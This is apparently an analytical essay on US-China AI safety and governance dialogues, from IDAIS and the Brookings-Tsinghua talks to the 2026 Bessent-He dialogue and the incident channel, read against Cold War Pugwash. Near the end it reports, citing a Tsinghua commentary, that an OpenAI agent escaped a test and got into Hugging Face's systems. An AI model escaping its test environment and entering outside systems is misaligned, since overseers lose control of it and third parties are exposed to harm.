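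ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026) reports that new border rules took effect on September 15. The rules allow the authorities to stop citizens from leaving China if those citizens engage in illegal activities that threaten national or industrial security. In The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), the French news agency AFP called the restrictions sweeping and linked them to a technology race in which each country accuses the other of theft.

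In the latest report, on 28 September, Bloomberg said that the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives now also need approval to travel, even for short trips. Business Standard's *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent*, which carries the report, says that this is not an outright ban, and that officials have already notified several people and plan to add more over time.

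Beijing has for years restricted travel by prominent university researchers, nuclear scientists and executives of state firms. Yao and Zhang, both professors, went to London in April 2026, so either they needed no permission or they got it. In either case, we can't tell from their travel whether anyone discussed the content of the meeting with them, and requiring an exit permit is a weaker form of control than issuing a directive.

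Official approval can still change what foreigners hear. Suppose an organiser invites twenty Chinese researchers, ten who favour strict limits on AI and ten who do not. If officials approve half of each group, the organiser meets five of each. If they approve eight who favour limits and two who do not, perhaps because limits are the current policy, the organiser will wrongly think that 80% of Chinese researchers favour them, even if all ten guests speak honestly.

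People with posts at Chinese companies are the most exposed to the new travel rules, and they have mostly signed at meetings in China. They account for seven signatures on the first four lists, six of them from the meetings in Beijing and Shanghai. The 2026 rules cannot explain this pattern because it predates them. It is easier to attend a meeting in your own city. But if approval to travel becomes hard to get, the organisers may have to hold more meetings in China for these people to attend at all. Similarly, Kapitsa could finally take part in Pugwash in 1960 because the conference was held in Moscow.

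### Careers abroad, joint papers and private companies

Most Soviet delegates spent their whole careers inside the Soviet system. Kapitsa was an exception. He worked in Cambridge until 1934, when the Soviet authorities refused to let him go back there. Yao and Zhang both built their reputations partly in the United States and could probably find a post abroad easily.

This should make them harder to pressure, provided they can leave. Zhou Peiyuan had also studied and worked in the United States, but he did not attend a Pugwash conference between 1960 and 1985. Soviet travellers commonly left their families at home, which gave them a strong reason to behave abroad and to return. The new Chinese rule on families may be meant only to protect technology, but it could have a similar effect on the executives it covers.

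The parallel with Pugwash is weakest in joint publication. The Soviet government would not even let the arms control journal of the early 1960s circulate in Russian, whereas Chinese and Western AI researchers routinely publish together. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (July 2026) had both Chinese and Western contributors. Its subjects include how to assess the risk that people will lose control of an AI system and how to verify that a system works as its designers specified.

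Readers have less need to know whether a scientist is independent when the scientist publishes a technical paper. If a Tsinghua researcher and a Berkeley researcher describe a method for testing a model, a third group can run the test without knowing who approved the Tsinghua researcher's trip. Others could have checked all the facts presented by Meselson's Moscow doctors in the same way if the doctors had brought the patients' records.

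Politics has begun to interfere with this too, and not only from the Chinese side. NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, refused papers from certain Chinese scholars for 2026 because of American sanctions. *Chinese groups push for neutral global AI governance*, a report from the minor technology site CoinGeek, says that the China Association for Science and Technology and several other scientific bodies then turned away from the conference. The association's party group had turned against Pugwash in 1960.

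That April, sixteen affiliated societies launched their own AI governance initiative, with a joint text against "technological hegemony, academic barriers" and exclusive "small circles". China Daily, a state newspaper, quotes the group's praise for China's record of balancing development with security. Topchiev would have found this language familiar. The societies had a real grievance, but their text is much better evidence of official policy than of what their scientists think. The London statement, which Yao and Zhang signed the same month, contains none of these complaints.

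The Soviet Union had no private companies comparable to China's AI companies. The chief executive of Zhipu has competitors, investors and customers, and his interests can differ from the government's, whereas a Soviet factory director answered only to his ministry. But a private employer offers less protection than one might expect, because the authorities can require selected Alibaba employees to ask permission before going abroad.

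### Did the dialogues change Chinese policy?

Zhang thinks they contributed. After the Venice meeting he said, in FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, that many governments had used the IDAIS statements as a reference in making policy, "including China". He was well placed to know, but he was also a founder describing his own project on the organisers' website, and he did not name a policy.

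The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, argues more carefully. It says a group of Chinese "policy entrepreneurs", people who promote an idea until officials adopt it, had long warned about catastrophic risks from AI. It considers the creation of China's AI safety association in early 2025 a significant victory for them and evidence that safety ideas from abroad can spread naturally into a different political system. But it doubts how much influence the association will have in China, and suggests watching how seriously top leaders take the subject at the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July.

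Events since then lend some support to this view. At the 2025 conference Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Politburo on AI that April, warned that people might lose control of AI that improves itself. A year later Xi Jinping told the same conference that China must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". DigiChina's *Forum*, a Stanford University discussion of the speech, calls this his first known mention of loss of control in connection with AI.

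A rival explanation is that Chinese policy was already moving. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects statements by Chinese officials and experts from as far back as 2017. MIRI, an American institute that campaigns for international limits on AI, was looking for encouraging statements and could leave out others. Even so, the dates count against the claim that the dialogues introduced the idea. In July 2023, three months before Ditchley, the Chinese ambassador, Zhang Jun, gave a speech to the UN Security Council, quoted by MIRI, in which he compared unregulated AI to a "runaway wild horse" and said humans should be able to stop it at critical moments.

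That does not rule out influence by scientists. Zeng Yi spoke at the same Security Council meeting and signed the Ditchley statement that October. Scientists like Zeng and Xue had been advising the government for years, and they could raise the same concerns with a ministry whether or not the conference took place. If they did have influence, IDAIS helped people who already had access, and their influence came mostly from that access.

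DigiChina doubts that Chinese leaders and safety researchers mean the same thing by "loss of control". An essay in the party's main theoretical journal, published the day before Xi's speech, suggests a broader idea that includes preserving human judgement and power in an age of AI. Safety researchers mean a system that escapes its operators, but a party leader may also be thinking of one that weakens the party's control over events.

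Better evidence of the dialogues' influence would be a proposal too specific for Beijing to have reached by itself. If a Chinese regulation banned AI systems that copy themselves without human approval, the dialogues' 2024 red lines would be a plausible source. General concern about control is much weaker evidence, because officials could have got it from the Security Council, their own engineers, or the news. The dialogues probably gave sympathetic Chinese experts some useful foreign support, but it is hard to show that they did more.

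### Sincere, useful or both

The Chinese participants may be independent scientists expressing a real concern within limits, or the government may tolerate their warnings because it finds them useful.

The London statement offers some support for the first reading. Its signatories wanted developers to delay the release of some systems, and thought such delays particularly important for open-weight models, which anyone can download and developers cannot recall afterwards. Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, are known for such models, so Yao and Zhang signed a recommendation that could be expensive for Chinese industry. Scientists chosen to make China look good could have done so without endorsing it.

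They said this to Chinese readers too. Zhang's institute published the passage on open-weight models in both English and Chinese, and the meaning is the same. The texts differ in small ways. The English has "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" at stake, while the Chinese has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives, which seems to be a translation error. We see no sign of the gap between public and internal accounts that we found after the Moscow conference of 1960, but we have no internal account to compare.

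The London statement also has clear limits. It is about terrorists, criminals and lone individuals, and it does not criticise cyberattacks by states, which neither Beijing nor Washington would mind. This omission cannot show that the Chinese signatories were under orders, because the Western scientists signed the same text and leaving out disputes between governments is a sensible way to reach agreement. Russell proposed the same rule to Topchiev in 1956.

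Good evidence also supports the second reading. Warnings about AI fit how Beijing presents itself. On 15 September 2026, after several American researchers had publicly warned of human extinction, a Foreign Ministry spokesman called for safeguards to stop AI from "getting out of control" and said that no single country or company could solve the problem alone. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports that he also backed a leading role for the United Nations, and that the authorities had released a new edition of their AI safety framework the day before. A famous Chinese scientist who calls for international cooperation makes this position more credible, whether or not anyone asked him to do so.

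The two readings are compatible, since a government doesn't need to instruct people who already say what suits it, and both are probably true of at least some participants. The first explains why Yao and Zhang founded the series. The second helps to explain why they have been able to continue it and why senior officials have been willing to hear the results.

For now, Western participants can reasonably take the technical judgement of a colleague like Yao about as seriously as they would take Bengio's, but they should not treat it as a forecast of what Beijing will do. They cannot know how the same colleague would behave if the policy changed. While Chinese leaders talk about preventing loss of control, a sincere scientist and an obedient one will both warn about it. Western participants could tell them apart only if the leadership decided that such warnings were slowing Chinese companies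 down, and by then the sincere one might no longer be able to attend.

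## Think-tank and government AI dialogues between the United States and China

The scientists at IDAIS can usually only recommend that governments and companies act. Other talks between the United States and China include former defence officials, employees of AI companies and, since 2024, government delegations. These participants are closer to the decisions, so they may be able to achieve more, but they also have more interests to protect.

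### Brookings and Tsinghua

The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) began talks on AI and national security in October 2019. John Allen, a retired general and then president of Brookings, led the American side, and Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister who also signed at IDAIS, led the Chinese side. In December 2020 the two published essays side by side in Noema on limiting military AI. One idea from the talks was to put certain targets off limits to AI-enabled weapons.

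The American group later included Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon until 2023. Like Jerome Wiesner at Pugwash, he could speak freely because he held no office, but he knew what officials would accept.

The two groups published a joint glossary of AI terms in 2024, more than four years after their first round. Such definitions can determine what an agreement covers. The Pentagon calls a weapon autonomous if, once switched on, it can select and attack targets without further human help. In a 2018 paper for the United Nations, China listed five features of such weapons, including that nobody can stop them once they have started. If both governments banned autonomous weapons under their own definitions, the United States would have to ground a drone that picks and attacks its own targets but that an operator can call back, while China could keep flying one.

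A glossary does not change either government's definition of a term, but negotiators can use it to see when they are about to agree on the term without agreeing on a rule.

Each institution invites its own side's participants. As with IDAIS, it is unclear whether Chinese officials approve or brief the Chinese participants. Fu's career makes contact with the Foreign Ministry likely, but CISS, the Tsinghua University centre, also publishes views that are mildly inconvenient for Beijing. It published a commentary on the official AI talks of 2026 complaining that China had not publicly set out a clear agenda, which left the United States to shape much of the discussion. A delegate who only repeated the official line would be unlikely to have written this, though it criticises Beijing's presentation rather than its policy.

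### Company staff in Geneva

In January 2024 the Financial Times reported that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had met privately in Geneva in July and October 2023 with Chinese experts from Tsinghua and other state-backed institutions. The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation, arranged the meetings. According to a participant, the American, British and Chinese governments knew about them.

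A chief executive who promises that outsiders will test his company's next model before its release can give the order immediately. No scientist at Pugwash could make that kind of promise, because scientists like Rotblat and Szilard could not order anyone to stop building bombs. Cyrus Eaton controlled companies, but they were in steel and railways.

Most company employees have no authority to commit their company. A safety researcher or policy adviser can offer a judgement or take an idea back to the chief executive, much as Topchiev took Szilard's proposal to Moscow. The Geneva meetings produced no public promise, and it is unclear whether anyone there had permission to make one. The Chinese companies ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not take part, so if an American developer had offered to delay a risky model provided its Chinese rivals did the same, nobody there could have accepted.

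At a government summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere and China's Zhipu, promised to publish their plans for handling severe risks before the next summit in February 2025. This promise committed Zhipu as a company, unlike its chief executive's signature on the IDAIS red lines, but Zhipu apparently missed the deadline, as did several Western companies. Still, anyone could check whether a company had published a plan, whereas Meselson could not verify the assurances he heard in Moscow.

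A company's promises cover only that company, and a new board or a bad quarter can end them. The companies also compete with the people they are talking to. OpenAI blocked developers in China from using its models in July 2024, and Anthropic cut off companies with majority Chinese ownership in September 2025. Anthropic's chief executive has also argued for tight controls on selling advanced chips to China. A Chinese expert who hears an Anthropic employee recommend caution has some reason to wonder whether it would mainly slow Chinese firms. The employee may be sincere, but the expert has the same difficulty judging that as Western scientists had with Topchiev.

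The American government can also interfere directly. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* reports that the Trump administration pressed Anthropic to disable access to two of its models worldwide after a hacking incident linked to China. If a company had promised foreign researchers access to those models, it might have been unable to provide it.

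### The China AI Safety and Development Association

Starting in late 2023, Britain and the United States set up government institutes to test advanced AI systems. China had no obvious counterpart until February 2025, when a group of Chinese institutions presented the China AI Safety and Development Association during an AI summit in Paris. Its members include Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a research academy under the industry ministry.

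In Chinese, the association is called a research network, which is more accurate. Fu Ying said in Paris that there were already plenty of institutes and that China wanted to emphasise collaboration. No single ministry runs the association. According to the Carnegie Endowment, it has government backing but links existing organisations rather than forming a new agency.

Britain's AI Security Institute, which is part of the science ministry, can commit to more than the Chinese association can. Suppose a foreign partner proposes that each side spend six weeks testing the same model and then exchange results. The British institute can assign its own staff and computers, though it may need a company's consent to test an unreleased model. The Chinese association would first have to find a member willing to do the work. If the model belonged to DeepSeek, it would also need DeepSeek's consent, and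 probably a ministry's approval to send the results abroad. The association can promise to attend a conference, nominate experts or ask its members to join a project, but it cannot commit a company or the government.

The American institute is also limited, because it belongs to the Commerce Department and its priorities follow the administration's. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping "safety" from the name. A Chinese partner who had planned joint safety work with the Biden administration would have had to find out which of that work the centre would still do.

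The association also makes it harder to count independent Chinese opinions. Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, who both speak at IDAIS as scientists, have also helped represent the Chinese network abroad, as has Fu. A Western official who hears the same proposal from the Tsinghua talks, IDAIS and the association may have heard from one small group three times, even if nobody has told its members what to say.

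### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping decided to hold the first official talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023. Their delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, with no formal connection to the company staff who also met there. Officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American group, and Yang Tao, who ran the Foreign Ministry's department for North America, led the Chinese one.

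Everyone at the meeting worked for a government, so both sides had instructions and knew that the other did too. This removed the inequality that made Pugwash so hard to interpret, where the Soviet state selected its delegates and Western scientists attended independently. The meeting was still not very productive. The delegations issued no joint statement, and afterwards the Americans described their concerns about Chinese misuse of AI while the Chinese side objected to American restrictions on its technology.

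Six months later, in Lima, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, from the Czech news site Centrum.cz, compares this agreement to the broader understanding on military AI that an American official announced in 2026.

The Lima statement was the closest thing to a commitment that these talks had produced, because the two leaders could give the necessary orders. But it was probably easy to make, since neither government is known to have wanted a machine to decide whether to fire nuclear missiles. The statement covered only the final decision, not the systems that inform it. If software wrongly reported 200 incoming missiles and a president had ten minutes to respond, a human would still make the decision, but would base it on the software's error.

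No second round took place before Biden left office in January 2025.

### Trade negotiators take over

The subject came up again when Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reports that both countries worried about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing AI. According to Fudan University's centre on AI governance, diplomats and science officials had handled the 2024 round, but trade negotiators now coordinated the subject. The centre said this was because the trade teams already met often and had a stable channel, and it expected the talks to lean towards trade questions such as export controls.

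Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, led the Chinese side. They held the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism in September, during the eighth round of trade consultations in New York, according to Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, which carries a statement by the Chinese Commerce Ministry. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) gives the same account in English. Both describe it as the first dialogue under that mechanism, which is accurate but omits the earlier talks in Geneva.

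The two men had far more authority than anyone at Pugwash. They could offer concessions on tariffs or investment and expect their governments to consider them seriously. But neither ran an army or an AI laboratory, so on military and AI matters they could negotiate only what their leaders approved and other departments were willing to carry out.

We know little about what the two sides said about AI. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) calls the exchanges in the trade consultations "candid, in-depth and constructive". The Commerce Ministry used almost the same words for its talks on tariffs. Such language reveals little about the meeting, as was true of the official statement from Moscow in 1960.

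The purpose of the talks was also not entirely cooperative. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials argued in July that talks on AI safety would give Washington insight into Beijing's progress, risks and vulnerabilities. The argument appeared in the South China Morning Post, so Chinese negotiators could presumably read it. The former officials were publicly recommending the kind of "fishing expedition" that an American official had suspected behind a Soviet invitation in 1967.

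### An alarm without a threshold

Trump and Xi met in Washington later that September. The White House published the results on the evening of the 25th, and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) summarises them. The two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November, and to set up a channel to report AI incidents to each other. Some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone".

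The two sides used different names for the subject. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, they had agreed to say "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, instead of "artificial intelligence". But two months later the Chinese magazine Caixin and the state news agency Xinhua were still writing about an "artificial intelligence" dialogue. The difference is harmless as long as both terms mean the same thing. If someone later argues that an ordinary program is not "super intelligence" and falls outside the agreement, the Brookings and Tsinghua glossary will be useful.

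A more serious problem is that nobody has explained which incidents call for an alert. Berkowitz pointed this out in September. On 17 November, EconoTimes, a minor news site, added in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

A hypothetical example shows why a threshold matters. An AI agent running in China attacks an American hospital network, and American officials think it equally likely to be an accident or a deliberate attack. The two governments have agreed on a clear rule, and China reports 90% of such accidents, but it also sends false alerts for 10% of deliberate attacks to disguise them as accidents. An alert would raise the chance that the attack was an accident from 50% to 90%, and the absence of one would lower it to 10%.

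Now suppose there is no clear rule for which accidents count, so Chinese officials report only 20% of them. If an alert arrives, the chance that an accident has happened still rises to 67%. But if none arrives, the chance falls only to 47%, and the Americans must decide how to respond knowing little more than they did before the two governments created the channel.

A clear rule is also dangerous because if an official forgets to send the alert, or does not know about the accident, the Americans will take his silence as evidence of an attack. Soviet diplomats could not get the location of Compound 19 from their own Defence Ministry. The people who staff the channel would therefore need quick access to AI companies as well as to each other.

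### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that he hoped the two countries would use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, keep human judgement in command, and prevent misunderstandings (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). These aims were more practical than anything in the September fact sheet. But he also warned that the two countries' interests would not always coincide.

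Nine days later, Trump and Xi met again for about an hour at a summit in Shenzhen. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, they appeared friendly, but new American restrictions on AI chips had just caused more friction.

The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also quotes him as saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". In Xinhua's less specific account, Xi told Trump that the countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Centrum.cz points out that the Chinese Foreign Ministry's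 account did not mention any limits on military systems.

The accounts are compatible, since "human control" could include control of weapons. But if Xi had accepted a rule for his armed forces, we might expect some trace of it in the Chinese text, since the Chinese government published the narrower nuclear statement in 2024. Most likely Xi made a general remark about human control, or agreed with one of Trump's, and Bessent gave it the most ambitious interpretation. Or the two men may have agreed on more and Beijing preferred not to publish it.

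Khrushchev may have made a similar mistake in 1962 when he took informal American remarks as an offer. In this case, a Chinese reader is less likely to make the mistake than an American one, because the commitments in the Chinese text are weaker.

The understanding would need much more work before anyone could check it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would work in practice or how anyone would monitor compliance. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm each attack. An operation with 300 drone strikes could therefore require one approval or 300, and if one were enough, an army could comply almost without changing how it fights.

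### The meeting due by November

The White House had promised another round of the dialogue by November. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, is the only known report that gives a date, 27 November. It says the two teams had been working in meetings and online to prepare the agenda, topics and participant list.

On 24 November the round still seemed to be ahead. Gilad Abiri (2026), in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, a column for Caixin, suggested that the two sides should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. It is unclear whether the meeting took place on the 27th, since there is no known result or public account of it from either government. The two sides may have met quietly or postponed it. The Shenzhen summit, which was supposed to advance the dialogue, did take place in November, but it was a conversation between presidents rather than the expert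 exchange that the White House had announced.

Even if the officials did meet, Trump had limited what they could offer. On 19 November, the day he met Xi, he told the other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and would not let anyone stifle AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). American officials could still exchange testing methods without contradicting him, but they would take a considerable risk if they offered binding limits on what companies release.

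### Who could promise what

The channels differ most in who can make a promise.

| Channel | Who selects | Who instructs | Who can give an undertaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings and Tsinghua | The two institutions; any official approval on the Chinese side is unclear | Nobody, on the American side; unclear on the Chinese side | Nobody, except about the talks themselves |
| Company meetings in Geneva, 2023 | The mediator, companies and Chinese institutions; the details are unclear | Employers, at least informally | Senior executives, for their own firms, if they attend or approve |
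| China AI Safety and Development Association | Its member institutions, with government backing | Unclear; some members report to ministries | Members, for their own research |
| Official talks, 2024 | The two governments | The two governments | Delegates within their instructions; leaders on larger matters |
| Official dialogue, from 2026 | The two governments, through their trade teams | The two leaders and their ministries | Bessent and He, within limits; Trump and Xi on military matters |

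Which American agencies lead the work depends heavily on who is president. In 2024 the National Security Council and the State Department led it, and in 2026 the Treasury did. A Chinese official who had spent 2024 getting to know his American counterparts had to start again. The Chinese leadership also moved AI from diplomats to trade negotiators, but Xi remained in charge throughout and could confirm in 2026 whatever he had accepted in 2024.

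Unofficial talks can survive such changes because their members do not lose their places after an election. The talks can also keep former officials like Kahl informed until their party returns to power. The early Pugwash members had this advantage without planning it, since Wiesner joined the White House weeks after he returned from Moscow.

### Preparation or mere sequence

The Brookings and Tsinghua talks began more than four years before the official ones, and the company meetings began almost a year before. This timing is weak evidence that they helped bring about the official talks. By the spring of 2024, Concordia AI had counted about eight unofficial or semi-official AI dialogues between China and Western countries in two years, so almost any official step would have followed one of them, whether or not that dialogue had any effect.

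The nuclear statement is the outcome that Brookings and Tsinghua are most likely to have influenced, because they had worked on military AI since 2019. But the American government did not need them for the idea. The United States, Britain and France had already declared in 2022 that humans would keep control of decisions about nuclear weapons, and in May 2024 an American official publicly urged China and Russia to do the same. The change in Lima was that China agreed. Experts at Tsinghua may well have helped by explaining to officials what the Americans meant and why China would give up little by agreeing. But we have no document showing that they did, and a direct American request is enough to explain the result.

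People who attended the company meetings told the Financial Times that some of their ideas contributed to a UN Security Council meeting in July 2023 and the British AI summit that November. Their claim is plausible, but like Millionshchikov's report on fifteen years of Pugwash, it comes from people with an interest in showing the meetings were useful.

As far as we can tell, the 2026 dialogue owes even less to earlier unofficial talks. Trade negotiators created it, and they seem to have started with basic questions. Before the September round, Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology, expected the two sides to try to agree on what counts as a frontier AI model. Recent accidents may have influenced the dialogue more than any think tank did. The Tsinghua commentary cites an OpenAI agent that escaped from a test in July and got into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company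 that hosts AI models. The two governments had already announced the talks in May, so the escape cannot explain the decision to hold them, but it may help explain why Bessent concentrated on the incident channel in September.

The unofficial talks may still have made the official ones easier. A negotiator who already knows that "autonomous" has two meanings can avoid a week of confusion, and he may not remember where he learned it. Such help would leave little trace in the records. But the people who most needed the glossary were now trade officials, and it is unclear whether any of them had read it.
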